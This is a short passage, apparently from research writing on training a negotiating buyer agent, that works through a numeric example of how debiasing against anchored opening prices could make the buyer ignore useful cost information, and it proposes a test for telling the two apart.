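Suppose the sellers' costs in training average 30 and the buyer's limit is 70, so the buyer learns to aim for 50. It then enters a market where sellers always ask for 30 more than their cost. A seller who opens at 90 therefore has a cost of 60, and any price between 60 and 70 would suit both sides, but a buyer that insists on 50 loses the deal. This side effect is only conjectured, but it follows from what such training would reward.

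Training in both kinds of market might prevent it, if the buyer is shown records of earlier sales that reveal whether opening prices follow costs. Researchers could then raise the opening price by a dollar in each market and measure how much the buyer's target price changes. A buyer aiming for an equal split should keep its target the same where opening prices are random and raise it by 50 cents where they follow costs. If the target moved in neither market, training would have removed the anchoring but taught the buyer to ignore useful information about costs.
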